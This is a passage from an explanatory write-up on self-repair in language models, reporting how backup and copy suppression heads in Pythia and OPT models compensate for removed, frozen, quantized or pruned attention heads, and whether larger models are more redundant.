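The freezing test in Pythia-12B showed that some heads can compensate strongly even when the backup response is small. Gupta and colleagues ran that test on all six models, then repeated it with the copy suppression heads frozen as well.

| Model | Backup heads frozen | Harm with normal responses | Harm with backups frozen | Harm with backups and suppression heads frozen |
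|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In Pythia-1B, a single backup head supplied at least 90% of the helpful increases, but freezing it caused a loss of only 0.10 logits. Freezing the suppression heads as well caused a further loss of 0.94. Apparently, the two kinds of repair can replace each other. While the backup head restores the prediction of the correct name, the suppression heads have as much to suppress as before. When the backup head is frozen, that prediction weakens, and the suppression heads probably suppress it less. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this interpretation directly.

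The larger models still had backups. Freezing the responses increased the harm at every size, most in Pythia-2.8B, by about 1.3 logits. With the responses frozen, the lead in the three largest models fell by more than the removed heads had directly contributed. Some of that extra harm must come from components that work less well without the removed heads or under the freezing. Larger models may therefore restore less overall partly because removing heads disrupts more of the later computation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may cancel out, but leave testing this to future work.

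### OPT models and compressed heads

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in four models from another family, OPT, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share of the deficit left after release rose with model size. In the largest model, the remaining deficit was slightly larger than the original, so the suppression heads were subtracting a little more than before. This replicates the decline in release, but it can't show whether total repair also declines because it leaves out the backup response and normalization.

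A test of quantization covers total repair in both families. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, so it weakens heads without removing them. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of name-copying heads to 4-bit integers, which allow at most 16 different values, and aimed for the same deficit of 0.5 logits. They then calculated how much of the deficit reached the output:

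| Family | Smallest model | Share reaching the output | Largest model | Share reaching the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M | 55% | 12B | 91% |
| OPT | 125M | 41% | 6.7B | 98% |

The larger model retained more of the damage in both families, although the amount retained didn't rise steadily with size across the Pythia models. Two Pythia models never reached the target deficit, so for those Gupta and colleagues used the largest deficit they could produce. Recovery also depended on how the heads were damaged. Pythia-410M fully restored a 0.5-logit deficit caused by zeroing heads, but less than half of a similar deficit caused by quantizing heads.

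Pruning gave less consistent results. Gupta and colleagues removed half the heads in each Pythia model, sparing the copy suppression heads. When the removed half included as many of the top name-copying heads as possible, repair declined with model size but stayed positive. When they chose the heads at random, repair varied around zero with no clear trend.

### Are larger models more redundant?

Larger models use more heads for each role, and removing five induction heads did far less damage to copying in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. These results suggest that models with more heads have more spares, but removing a fixed number of heads can also do less damage simply because each head contributes less.

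Suppose a small model has ten name-copying heads that each add 0.4 logits, and other heads fully restore whatever an experimenter removes. A large model has 100 such heads that each add 0.04 logits, and nothing compensates for a removed head. Removing one head would have no effect in the small model and would lose only 0.04 logits in the large one, so the heads in both models would seem highly redundant. Removing half of the heads would still have no effect in the small model, but the large model would lose 2 of the 4 logits its heads add together. Only the small model's heads are redundant in the sense that other heads can replace them.

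Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that real Pythia models differ somewhat in this direction. They undermine the assumption that compensation grows with size, at least for copying a name from the prompt. They don't establish a general decline, because they cover only one task with templated sentences. Also, the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B restored a much larger share on factual prompts than Pythia-6.9B did on this task.

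Gupta and colleagues measured repair in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues patched heads in a model almost six times that size, but didn't measure how much the later layers restored. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, but removed directions from its residual stream instead of heads. None of these experiments shows how much a current frontier model would compensate for missing heads, and outside researchers can't run the test on models whose developers keep the weights private. Applying the Pythia trend to such models would mean extrapolating far beyond 12 billion parameters, and the trend isn't steady even within the range tested.
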